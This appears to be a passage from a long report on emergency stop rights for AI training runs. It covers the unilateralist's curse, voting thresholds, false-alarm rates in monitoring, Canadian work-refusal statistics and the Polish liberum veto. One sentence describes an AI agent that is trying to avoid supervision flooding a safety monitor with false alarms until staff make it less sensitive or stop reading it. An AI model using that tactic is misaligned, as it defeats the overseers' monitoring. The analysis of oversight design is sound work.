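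The same problem arises when any one person can block an action that needs everyone's cooperation, because the most pessimistic person then determines what happens. Some writers call this the "bureaucrat's curse". Bostrom and colleagues describe it as the original problem "with merely the sign reversed". Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out of the United Nations. The comparison is imperfect because the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, while some vetoes reflect national interests.

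Giving everyone at a company the right to stop a run can cause too many stops, because the person who most overestimates the danger can halt a run that is harmless and worth continuing.

The unilateralist's curse does not by itself favour either stopping or proceeding. If any of 20 employees could publish a model's weights, the most optimistic of them would decide, and if any of the 20 could permanently forbid publication, the most pessimistic would. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when people can undo the action, although undoing it wastes resources, and people who disagree may waste more by repeatedly reversing each other. Colleagues can lift a mistaken overnight stop in the morning, but they cannot recall published weights. The curse therefore gives a company good reason to require wide agreement before publication, and less reason to do so before a short pause.

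### Twenty people and one run

In the 20-person example, the chance that nobody misreads a harmless run is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so if one person can stop a run, 64% of harmless runs are stopped. Requiring two people to agree lowers this to 26%, and requiring three lowers it to 8%.

On these figures alone, the company should require three people to stop a run. But suppose a run is dangerous and only three of the 20 can see why, perhaps because nobody else understands how the sandbox connects to the network. If each of the three independently notices the danger half the time, all three miss it one time in eight. A rule that lets one person stop the run would therefore stop 87.5% of these runs, while a rule that requires three people would stop only 12.5%.

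To compare the rules, a company also needs to know what the stops cost. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that stopping a dangerous run averts $5 billion of harm on average, and that a false stop costs $50 million, or $2 million if it lasts only one night. Suppose also that one run in 100 is dangerous. The last two columns show the average saving over 100 runs, after subtracting the cost of the stops.

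| People who must agree | Harmless runs stopped | Dangerous runs stopped | Net saving if a stop costs $50 million | Net saving if a stop costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 87.5% | $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2 | 26% | 50% | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 3 | 8% | 12.5% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

Requiring one person or two to stop a run makes little difference when stops are expensive, but requiring only one is clearly better when stops are cheap, even though nearly two-thirds of harmless runs are then stopped. This is the main argument for letting one person make a short stop that ends unless others extend it. The argument assumes that investigators can avert as much harm in one night as in a longer pause, and that they still take the alarm seriously after dozens of false ones.

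The table also leaves out lucky stops. The 17 people who can't see the danger still raise false alarms at their usual rate. If the company counted these alarms towards the total, the three-person rule would stop 43% of dangerous runs instead of 12.5%. But many of these stops would be about the wrong problem, so investigators might find a harmless explanation and restart the run without discovering the real danger.

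### Shared mistakes and shared information

These calculations assume that each person judges independently. At the opposite extreme, all 20 people might watch the same monitor and believe whatever it shows. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless runs and 50% of dangerous ones, the company stops exactly those runs, whether stopping requires one person's objection or all 20. Giving more people a veto then causes no extra false stops and catches no extra dangers.

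Most groups are in between. Suppose 3% of harmless runs produce a confusing log message that alarms everybody, and separate mistakes bring each person's false alarm rate to 5%. The share of harmless runs that at least one person stops falls from 64% to 36%. However, requiring more people to agree to stop can't reduce that share below 3%, because the same message alarms everyone.

People can also share what they know. If one of the three people notices a danger, shows the logs to the other two and convinces them, a three-person rule could catch up to 87.5% of dangers instead of 12.5%. This takes time, and it works only if the evidence is clear enough to persuade people who didn't notice the problem.

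Talking to a colleague also removes false alarms. Suppose everyone who is alarmed first asks one colleague, who correctly explains away four in five false alarms but wrongly dismisses one in five real dangers. Each person's rate of false alarms falls from 5% to 1%, so somebody stops 18% of harmless runs instead of 64%. The share of dangerous runs stopped falls much less, from 87.5% to 78%. In this example, asking one colleague works better than requiring a second person's agreement, which stops 26% of harmless runs and only 50% of dangerous ones.

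The colleague's advice has to be independent too. If all three people who can see the danger ask the same person, and she makes the same mistake with each, they stop only 70% of dangerous runs. Similarly, an experienced colleague's "bladder effect" explanation helped the Deepwater Horizon crew accept a worrying pressure reading. The person with the concern should therefore keep the final say, and preferably ask someone who has not already heard the reassuring explanation.

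### What to do about an urgent alarm

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest that people do this by discussing the decision, discounting their own judgement, or deferring to the group.

Their model shows why group decisions are attractive. Suppose five people judge a run, and the right decision is better than the wrong one by one standard deviation of their errors. The chances of a mistake under four rules are:

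| Who decides | Chance of stopping a harmless run | Chance of letting a dangerous run continue |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can stop it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five, by averaging their estimates | 1% | 1% |

Averaging works best because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. But the table assumes that all five have equally good information. If only three of 20 people can see a danger, they must persuade eight others to win a majority vote.

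Discussion takes time. When the engineer on night duty noticed the strange messages at two in the morning, the launch committee wasn't due to meet until nine. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information can take time and resources, and that people may still disagree once they have all the facts. For an urgent alarm, it makes more sense to pause the run before discussing the evidence. The engineer can still phone a colleague, provided she can stop the run if nobody answers.

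People can discount their own judgement without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth, since they will probably win only if they have overestimated it. Similarly, a person who can act alone should ask how good the action would look if everyone else thought it was a bad idea. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the best rule is for each person to act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people can act, or more than 1 when four can. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) applies the same advice to vetoes, arguing that if many people can block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefits before deciding.

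How much the engineer should discount her own alarm depends on who else has seen the evidence. Suppose she puts the danger at 30%, and two equally skilled colleagues have read the same logs without becoming alarmed. If each colleague notices half of all real dangers and mistakes 5% of harmless runs for dangerous ones, she should lower her estimate to about 11%. She should still stop the run, because the company's threshold is 1%. If all 19 of her colleagues were equally skilled and had read the logs without concern, her estimate should fall to about two in a million, and she should let the run continue. But if they are all asleep, her estimate should stay at 30%, and being humble just because 20 people can stop the run would lead her to ignore a good reason to act.

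Deferring to the group can mean letting one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues use a deliberately silly example in which only the tallest person may act. This rule removes the curse, because the decision no longer goes to whoever has the most extreme estimate, but it doesn't protect anyone from the tallest person's errors. A company could instead let a skilled team lead decide, though in an emergency the danger might grow while people looked for the lead.

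Another option is to hold a majority vote, or to imagine one. An engineer with no time to consult anyone could ask herself whether most of her colleagues would stop the run. She should assume they have seen the logs, because otherwise she might talk herself out of acting on something only she has seen. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss whether the vote should include everyone the decision affects or only the people who can act. For an escaped model, everyone affected would include the public, who may suffer much of the harm but gain little if the run finishes on time.

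"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also recommends following existing laws or customs if doing so would remove the curse. This is the most useful form of deference for an urgent alarm, because the group can make its decision in advance. If a company has agreed that any engineer may halt a run overnight when she can't explain a model's behaviour, an engineer who does so is following the group's rule. OpenAI's instruction to pause within 30 minutes unless staff can show that an alert is false works in a similar way. The company can set the evidence threshold with the number of possible false alarms in mind, so the engineer doesn't have to decide during the alarm how much to discount her own judgment.

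In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. This is a good precedent for pausing a whole field, where people have time to reach agreement, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to halt a model that may be escaping.

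### Is the curse mostly good?

Many people in history were right to act alone. In the 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded that their principle might have the "embarrassing" implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The 2016 version leaves out Galileo but discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to those documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them.

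*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. According to the essay, a principle of conformity would add to the strong pressure people already face not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way of doing things.

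Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations for the historical record of people acting alone. These people may have been lucky, or they may have counteracted a general tendency to defer too much. If people still defer too much, removing the curse without removing the excess deference could make decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the record may look better than it is, because people may remember the successes of lone action more readily than its failures.

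Excess deference is a serious problem for stop rights. Pilots hardly ever abandon an unstable approach, and workers often continue a job they think is unsafe. If people rarely use a stop right, the curse may cause far fewer false stops than the model predicts, but their hesitation also prevents stops that are needed. Suppose each of the 20 people acts on only one alarm in five. Somebody then stops 18% of harmless runs, the same as when everyone asks a colleague for advice, but only 27% of dangerous runs, compared with 78% when they ask for advice. Rather than rely on its employees' reluctance to prevent false stops, a company should encourage them to raise concerns and give them somebody knowledgeable to consult.

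If a company discourages disagreement and its staff learn to think alike, their agreement also becomes weaker evidence. A reader of the essay points to Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and gives more weight to a conclusion when forecasters who usually disagree all reach it. The reader recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which resembles the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues, "comply in action, defy in thought". Both slogans suit a decision to publish a model's weights, but waiting for others to agree before acting on an urgent alarm could leave the danger unchecked for hours.

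A veto can also prevent a small group from abusing its power. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle could help powerful groups act together. They give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which is safer for everyone else when any member can break it up. If five executives always defer to the majority, three of them can launch a model over the serious objections of the other two. Giving each executive the right to stop a launch makes that harder, which may justify some false stops.

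Armstrong accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions already manage the curse in many situations. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even if she is more optimistic than others would be, because later tests look for those side effects. Toyota's andon cord also works because a team leader checks each pull immediately.

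Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three. People have little experience of such dangers, so their estimates vary widely. In the five-person example, doubling the typical error raises the chance that somebody stops a harmless run from 58% to 84%. But wider disagreement also makes it more likely that one of several developers will wrongly decide that a dangerous model is safe to release. Armstrong's argument is therefore a reason to be wary of letting one person either impose a long halt or approve an irreversible launch.

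### How many people should have to agree?

Economists have studied a similar choice in organisations that approve or reject projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a "polyarchy", such as two independent firms, where a project goes ahead if either firm approves it, with a "hierarchy", such as two levels of a bureaucracy, where it goes ahead only if both approve it.

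Suppose each of the two reviewers independently approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the better one depends on whether the disputed projects are worth doing on average. Here the reviewers disagree about 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one, the disputed projects are a net loss, so the hierarchy is better.

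Sah and Stiglitz also show that requiring every reviewer to approve a project is equivalent to letting any reviewer veto it. A company that gives all five members of its launch committee a veto has therefore required all five to agree before it can launch.

Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the system. In the economists' model, reviewers in a hierarchy approve projects more readily than reviewers in a polyarchy because they know someone else will also check them. This reduces the number of good projects the hierarchy rejects. At an AI company, however, it could be dangerous if each of five reviewers relied on the other four to read the safety case carefully.

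Most committees require more than one approval but fewer than all. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, calculate the best number for a committee whose members vote separately. It depends on how likely members are to reject a good project or approve a bad one, and on how the expected loss from bad projects compares with the expected gain from good ones. If the two error rates are equal and the expected loss equals the expected gain, a simple majority is best. The worse the projects are overall, the more approvals the committee should require.

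A company has a reason to require more votes to resume a run after an alarm than to start one, because the run is then more likely to be dangerous. In the earlier example, one run in 1,000 was dangerous, but the chance rose to 2.9% after an alarm. Suppose delaying a harmless run costs $50 million, letting a dangerous one go ahead costs $5 billion, and each of five reviewers makes the wrong judgement 30% of the time. Two approvals out of five are then enough to justify starting a run, but resuming one after an alarm takes four, even though the company accepts the same level of risk both times.

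Requiring all five to approve would be too strict in this example. Unanimity would keep 83% of harmless runs stopped after an alarm, compared with 47% if four approvals were enough. It would let through only 0.2% of dangerous runs instead of 3%, but that wouldn't be worth the extra delay. If the possible harm were ten times larger, unanimity would be the best rule.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members judge independently and tell one another only whether they approve. Reviewers who discuss their reasons and look at different evidence could make a better decision with fewer votes.

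## What happens when stops are mistaken or made in bad faith?

Even careful and honest people will stop many harmless runs, because most alarms are false when real danger is rare. A company can usually tolerate these mistakes if each stop is short, although staff who handle many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. Stops made in bad faith can do more damage. In the 18th century, Poland's neighbours helped paralyse its parliament by bribing individual members to use their vetoes. An AI company could prevent most such abuse by keeping every stop brief and narrow. Punishing people who can't justify a stop would also prevent some abuse, but it would discourage honest people from stopping dangerous work.

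### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's monitor checks 20,000 sessions of AI agents' work in a year, and one session in 200 is dangerous. The monitor flags 90% of the dangerous sessions and 5% of the harmless ones:

- Of the 100 dangerous sessions, it flags 90.
- Of the 19,900 harmless sessions, it flags 995.

Staff get about three alerts a day. Only 90 of the 1,085 alerts, or about 8%, are real, even though the monitor judges 95% of all sessions correctly. An 8% chance of danger is still well above the 1% evidence threshold in the earlier examples, so the company should act on every alert.

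Making the monitor better at spotting danger would hardly change these proportions, because harmless sessions far outnumber dangerous ones and produce most of the alerts. Even if it flagged all 100 dangerous sessions, only 9% of alerts would be real. If it instead flagged only 1% of the harmless sessions, 31% of alerts would be real.

A second check also helps. If another monitor with the same error rates but independent mistakes reviewed the 1,085 alerts, it would confirm 131 of them, of which 62% would be real, but it would also dismiss nine real dangers. The company could avoid most of that loss by pausing the session at the first alert and using the second check to decide how long the pause should last.

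The figures in this example are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones for Control Room.

### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Roulston and Smith's threshold for weather warnings depends on how much false alarms weaken people's response. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in tornado warnings, because false alarms are so common there. In 2008, three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings were not followed by a confirmed tornado in the area and period they covered.

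In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. A typical increase in that share (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Earlier researchers had expected false alarms to weaken people's response to warnings but had found little evidence of it.

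Later studies had conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but their own impressions of the false alarm rate made no difference. Later surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States found no link between a county's actual rate and whether residents took shelter. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which matter most but don't show why people died. The surveys asked people what they did or would do, which they may not remember or predict accurately. The evidence therefore supports some caution about false alarms, but not a confident estimate of the harm they do.

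Hospital staff are a closer comparison, since the same few people answer alarms all day. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed each day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and found that the nurses responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action.

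Making a monitor more sensitive could lead staff to catch fewer dangers. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of dangers, and staff wrongly dismiss 5% of the real alerts when there are three alerts a day. They catch 85.5% of dangers. The company then adjusts the monitor to flag 98% of dangers, but it also flags three times as many harmless sessions. If the extra work makes staff dismiss 20% of the real alerts, they catch about 78% of dangers.

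Automatic stops solve only part of this problem, because tired investigators may still restart a dangerous session too quickly. A company can reduce the strain on staff by showing them how likely each alert is to be real, so they don't have to treat an 8% alert like an 80% one. In one economic model of tornado warnings, warnings that state a probability would bring almost twice the net benefit of the current yes-or-no warnings.

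### What Canada's figures on refused work show

Workers in federally regulated Canadian industries, such as banking, airlines and railways, may refuse work they reasonably believe to be dangerous. In 2013 the government proposed narrowing the legal definition of danger. Officials told a House of Commons committee that more than 80% of refusals over the previous ten years had ended in a finding of no danger, even after appeals (*HUMA Committee Meeting*, 2013). In a parliamentary debate, a member of the governing party cited the same figure and said the rules should be clear "so that workers and employers do not abuse them" (openparliament.ca, 2013).

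The government's later figures for cases that reached the labour ministry, from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program*, are somewhat lower until the final year:

| Fiscal year | Danger | No danger | Share with no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 35 | 73 | 68% |
| 2012–13 | 32 | 86 | 73% |
| 2013–14 | 31 | 65 | 68% |
| 2014–15 | 22 | 56 | 72% |
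| 2015–16 | 4 | 17 | 81% |

About 30% of refusals involved a real danger, which is a good record compared with the tornado warnings or the hospital alarms. Refusals were also rare. Officials told the committee that they handled 150 to 200 a year, more than the ministry later counted. The law covered about 1.25 million workers, so even 200 refusals would be fewer than two for every 10,000 workers. The officials complained that refusals kept inspectors from preventing accidents and sometimes made them travel in the middle of the night. But there were about 80 inspectors, so each would have handled two or three refusals a year.

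The unions disputed what the 80% figure meant. Chris Aylward of the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union of government employees, told the committee that a finding of no danger could simply mean the danger was less serious. In many such cases, he said, inspectors still ordered the employer to comply with the law. An opposition member asked how many, and the officials replied that their data couldn't link those findings to the orders. Aylward also said employers had been giving inspectors more than 5,000 promises a year to correct violations, but few of these can have resulted from refusals, since there were at most 200 refusals a year.

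In another exchange on openparliament.ca, an official responded to the suggestion of abuse by pointing out that the 80% of cases in which inspectors found no danger "weren't deemed illegitimate". A worker can reasonably refuse to enter a tank that turns out to be safe, just as the engineer on night duty can sensibly stop a run because of a logging fault. The figures also leave out disputes that employers and workers settled themselves. If an employer agrees that a machine is dangerous and repairs it, the case never reaches the ministry, so the cases that do probably include a higher share of false alarms than refusals in general.

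Ontario, which has its own law, had a more extreme result during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to legal commentary published by Mondaq, the authorities upheld only one of 280 work refusals between January and June 2020. A ministry spokeswoman explained in Canadian HR Reporter that employers and workers could often settle such concerns without an inspector's order. Some workplaces were dangerous, since inspectors also issued 23 orders to stop work because of COVID-19 that spring. The low number of successful refusals reflects the strictness of the legal test more than the honesty of the workers.

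### What happened when Canada tightened the rules

The federal government narrowed its definition of danger in 2014. According to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, which hears appeals, work now counts as dangerous only if it presents an imminent or serious threat to someone's life or health and needs immediate correction. The government also gave the minister power to end an investigation early if a refusal was trivial, frivolous, vexatious or in bad faith. Aylward had warned that employers could then discipline frightened workers before any impartial investigation, and that fear of this would deter refusals.

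Refusals that reached the ministry fell by 73% in the first full year, from 78 to 21. Those that involved a real danger fell from 22 to four, a slightly steeper drop than for the others. If the new rules had discouraged only baseless refusals, the number involving a real danger should have stayed about the same. However, some hazards that counted as dangers before 2014 no longer did, and workplaces may have resolved more cases themselves. Employment and Social Development Canada collected no data that could identify the cause. These figures can't prove that Aylward was right, but they give no sign that the stricter rules separated honest refusals from abusive ones.

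An AI company that received many mistaken stops might be tempted to make a similar change and accept only stops for "serious and imminent" danger. It would then get fewer stops, and its managers might take this as proof that the rule was working, even if people were ignoring real dangers.

### How one member could end a parliament

The best-known case of a veto that ruined an institution comes from the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state in eastern Europe. Its parliament, the Sejm, made decisions unanimously because the nobles it represented considered themselves equal. Under a custom called the *liberum veto*, or free veto, any deputy could call out "I do not allow it", which ended the session and cancelled every law it had already passed.

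The veto became more destructive over time. At first a deputy could block individual laws, and colleagues often persuaded or bullied a lone objector into giving way. In the mid-17th century, the Sejm began to treat all the laws of a session as a single package, so an objection to one law defeated the rest. In 1669 a deputy used the veto to end a session early. In 1688 the Sejm dissolved before it had chosen its presiding officer.

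Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no legislation, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. The veto ended a larger share of sessions in later reigns. Under King John III Sobieski, who ruled from 1674 to 1696, it ended half of them. Under Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session escaped dissolution, according to *Liberum veto*, an article on the Lithuanian history website ldkistorija.lt.

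Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to block reforms that might have strengthened the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. One deputy's veto was enough, so a foreign ruler didn't need to win over a majority. *The Liberum Veto*, an article that compares the Commonwealth with today's European Union and NATO, argues that Russia used the veto to undermine the country and, with other methods, eventually destroy it.

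Bribery wasn't the only motive for using the veto. According to ldkistorija.lt, a faction of nobles was usually behind a broken session. Some local assemblies also told their deputies to end the session if it approved a particular tax or a war. King John Casimir supported the veto because it helped him control sessions that opposed him. The rules did not require anyone to give a good reason for using it.

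The Commonwealth partly avoided the veto by holding special sessions, called confederated sejms, where a majority could decide. In the 1760s it also introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters. Conservatives, with foreign support, defended the veto in other areas until the constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished it. The reform came too late to save the country. Russia and Prussia took more of its territory in 1793, and together with Austria they took the rest in 1795.

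*The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* argues that the veto's main effect was to protect religious freedom and keep the peace in a deeply divided country, while other European states fought religious wars and their kings gained absolute power. A minority that can block any law is hard to persecute. A veto protects against a reckless majority of executives in a similar way, but the Polish-Lithuanian veto did serious harm once the deputies could no longer pass laws at all.

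A stop right can be more limited than the liberum veto, which ended a parliamentary session for good. A stop can expire after a night and apply to one run instead of everything the company is doing, and someone can examine the reason for it the next morning. The Polish example is therefore a strong argument against letting one person permanently block a launch, but a much weaker one against letting that person pause it.

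### Safety stoppages as a bargaining tool

Workers in Australia can stop work over a safety risk without it counting as a strike. In 2003 a government inquiry into the building industry, led by the former judge Terence Cole, concluded that unions had misused safety as a weapon in other disputes. It warned that this trivialised safety and distracted people from real hazards. The unions rejected the inquiry as a political attack and said building workers faced plenty of real dangers.

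A stoppage can be a bargaining tactic and still concern a real hazard. A union that wants higher pay might overlook a loose handrail for weeks, then stop work over it on the day of a large concrete pour, when delay costs the employer most. If investigators consider only whether the hazard was real, the union will win, but if they consider only its motives, the handrail may go unfixed.

Australia's Fair Work Act 2009 tries to distinguish mistaken stops from those made in bad faith. A safety stoppage doesn't count as industrial action if workers have a reasonable concern about an imminent risk and don't unreasonably refuse other safe work. The worker has to prove that this exception applies. If a stoppage is unlawful industrial action, the employer must withhold at least four hours' pay, even if it lasted ten minutes. This penalises people who use safety as a pretext, but also honest workers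 who can't prove their concern was reasonable.

Under the safety law that most Australian states and territories have adopted, workers elect health and safety representatives. Once trained, these representatives can tell colleagues to stop dangerous work, but they must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent. If a representative uses the power for an improper purpose, a court or tribunal can disqualify them. The other workers keep their own right to stop, so the penalty falls on the person who abused the power.

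### Who might misuse a stop at an AI company

Factions inside the company are probably the most likely source of abuse, and they may not see themselves as dishonest. Until the early 1990s, IBM let any department head veto a strategy for the whole company through a procedure called "non-concur". Disputes went to more senior managers and often took months to settle. The departments came to behave like separate companies, until a new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, abolished the procedure.

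Teams at an AI company compete for chips. If stopping one team's run frees 10,000 chips for another, someone on the second team may find a weak safety concern more convincing than she otherwise would. Two research leaders who disagree about which model to build could also stop each other's runs. One simple precaution is to give the freed chips to a team that had no part in the stop.

A competitor could try to bribe an employee, as the Commonwealth's neighbours bribed deputies. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would accept. The chance that at least one person with a stop right would accept is 2% if 20 people have the right and 63% if 1,000 people do. A company that gives everyone the right should assume somebody might abuse it.

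A rival could bribe an employee to stop a launch, but it would gain little if stops are short. A one-night delay is less than 1% of a four-month lead, and the employee would risk a career and perhaps prosecution. The bribe would be worth much more if one person could delay a launch for months. A rival could also trigger a joint pause dishonestly, as Alaga and Schuett warn.

Foreign governments have the money to bribe an employee into stopping a frontier run, and they can also use threats. But an employee with enough access to stop a run may also be able to copy its logs, or even the model weights, and a spy would probably rather steal secrets quietly than risk exposure by halting the run. The danger of a malicious stop is greater at critical moments, such as when a model is helping to defend computer networks during an international crisis. A company could exclude such services from the ordinary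 stop right and name a few people who can stop them.

Employees might also stop runs to win higher pay or to protest a contract, such as one with the military. A united workforce has plenty of power without a stop right. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. A stop right matters more to a small group that can't persuade its colleagues. An objection to a contract, even a sincere one, isn't evidence that a particular run is dangerous, and the company should deal with it through another process.

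An intruder, or an AI agent trying to avoid supervision, could also deliberately set off hundreds of false alarms until staff made the monitor less sensitive or stopped reading its reports. The company should therefore investigate a sudden rise in false alarms before it adjusts the monitor.

### Which safeguards would also discourage honest stops

Any safeguard that makes stopping harder or riskier for a dishonest person may do the same for an honest one. The least harmful safeguards reduce what a dishonest person can gain from a stop without making it harder or riskier to stop.

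| Safeguard | Effect on bad-faith stops | Effect on honest stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Makes a single stop nearly worthless as a weapon | Little, if someone investigates before the limit |
| Stopping only the run concerned | Prevents one person from holding up the whole company | Little, unless the danger extends to other runs |
| Stopping only for proven, serious danger | Removes weak pretexts | Strongly discourages early warnings |
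| Review afterwards | Reveals suspicious patterns over time | Little if reviewers ask for reasons; strong if they look for someone to blame |
| Recording the stopper's name | Makes abuse traceable | Moderate, depending on who can see the name |
| Protection only for good faith | Allows punishment of clear abuse | Strong if the stopper has to prove good faith |

A time limit on stops works well because an abuser has to act again each time one expires. With one-night stops, delaying a run by two weeks would take 14 stops in a row. The company could also require a second person's agreement before anyone stops the same run twice on the same evidence. An honest engineer loses little, because one night is usually enough to show her colleagues what worried her. But a stop should not expire before anyone has looked at the logs, or a dangerous run could restart on a Sunday night because the investigators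 were away for the weekend.

Reviewers can't identify abuse by counting mistaken stops. If 8% of alerts are real, as in the first example, an honest person who acts on ten of them has a 42% chance of being wrong every time. After 30 stops, that chance is still 7%. Reviewers learn more by asking what the person saw, whether she described it accurately, and whether her stops always seem to affect the same rival team or fall just before a pay negotiation. Fabricated evidence is a much stronger sign of bad faith than real evidence that turned out to have a harmless explanation.

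A log with names helps reviewers find these patterns and lets investigators know whom to ask. But people who expect trouble for speaking up often stay silent. In a 2022 survey of employees in federally regulated Canadian industries, about 36% of those who had experienced harassment or violence at work had not reported the most serious incident to their employer. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program, 2026* (2026) lists fear of negative consequences as the most common reason, at 44%. Harassment is more personal than a suspicious log, so these figures may not apply to stopping a run. A company could still reduce the fear by showing the name only to investigators and a small review group that excludes the stopper's managers.

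The Polish veto shows that knowing who called a stop is not enough. A deputy had to object in person, so his colleagues could see who had ended the session, but they had no accepted way to overrule him. A company needs to be able to suspend a person's right to call stops if a review finds they abused it, as Australian tribunals can disqualify a safety representative.

The fairness of protecting only stops made in good faith depends a lot on who has to prove what. *Health and Safety Legislation in Canada*, a guide from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), explains that federal employers may discipline a worker for abusing the right to refuse, but only after all investigations and appeals have ended. The worker must be able to prove that they had reasonable grounds. The delay protects workers from a manager's first angry reaction, but having to prove their grounds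 puts them at a disadvantage.

These decisions can also take months. On 3 March 2023, an employee of Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, refused to work. Eight months later, on 1 November, a labour official decided that the refusal was frivolous, which does not necessarily mean dishonest, and needed no further investigation. The Federal Court later dismissed the employee's challenge to that decision. An engineer at an AI company who had to wait eight months to learn whether she would keep her job would probably hesitate to stop another run.

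Even a small risk of wrongful punishment would discourage stops. The engineer described earlier, who has $3 million of shares, would save $300,000 by making a justified stop. If the company dismisses people only for bad faith, but its reviewers wrongly find bad faith in 1% of honest false stops, each honest false stop costs her $30,000 on average. Considering only her own money, she gains from stopping a run only when the chance of danger is above 9%. The alerts in the first example have an 8% chance of being real, so she would ignore all of them.

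The company should therefore have to prove that an employee who stopped a run knew there was no danger, or invented the evidence, before punishing her. Some dishonest employees would escape punishment because their motives are hard to prove. If stops are short, each dishonest employee would cost the company about $2 million a night in the running example. The company could also suspend their right to stop runs on weaker evidence than it needs to dismiss them. An honest employee who lost this right by mistake would still have her job and could ask a colleague to stop the run.

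## How should the decision to restart be made?

Short stops do little harm only if something reliably ends them. Requiring many people to agree before work resumes guards against a single leader who is too eager to restart. But it can also make each signer less careful, and a slow process can delay work for weeks without finding any danger. The evidence reviewers require and what happens when they disagree matter more than the number of signatures.

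### Why ask many people?

The best reason for wide agreement is that knowledge is scattered. In the 20-person example, only three people could see why a run was dangerous. If the company picks five of the 20 at random to approve the restart, there is a 40% chance that it picks none of those three. With ten approvers, the chance falls to 11%.

Requiring wide agreement also makes it harder for one person with a launch date to meet to push a restart through. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects organisations to favour the people with the least cautious estimates of danger unless strong safeguards prevent it.

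A company can get much of this protection without a large committee. Before restarting, it could always consult the person who stopped the run and someone who knows the part of the system that worried her. She doesn't need a veto, since she may be reluctant to admit a false alarm, but the people who want to restart should have to answer her concern in writing.

### When everyone has to say yes

Requiring unanimity to restart may not be the safest rule, even though it lets a single doubter keep a dangerous run stopped. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) challenged the case for unanimity in *Convicting the Innocent*, a paper about juries. They assumed that jurors want the right verdict and, when voting, consider the situations in which their own vote would decide the outcome.

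Their argument also applies to the earlier example of five reviewers who must decide whether to resume a run after an alarm. The chance of danger is 2.9%, the company should restart only if it is below 1%, and each reviewer reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. Suppose all five must approve, and one of them thinks the run looks dangerous:

1. If any of the other four refuses, the run stays stopped whatever she does. Her vote matters only if all four approve.
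2. If they approve only when the run looks safe to them, four approvals are strong evidence of safety. Combined with her own worrying reading, they put the chance of danger at 0.2%.
3. That is below 1%, so she should approve as well.

Every reviewer can reason this way, but if they all approved regardless of how the run looked to them, the company would learn nothing from their votes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer calculated the equilibrium. Reviewers who think the run looks safe always approve, and those who think it looks dangerous sometimes approve, about one time in four with these figures.

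| Approvals needed | How reviewers vote | Harmless runs that resume | Dangerous runs that resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | Each follows her own reading | 17% | 0.2% |
| Five of five | Each considers when her vote matters | 28% | 2.5% |
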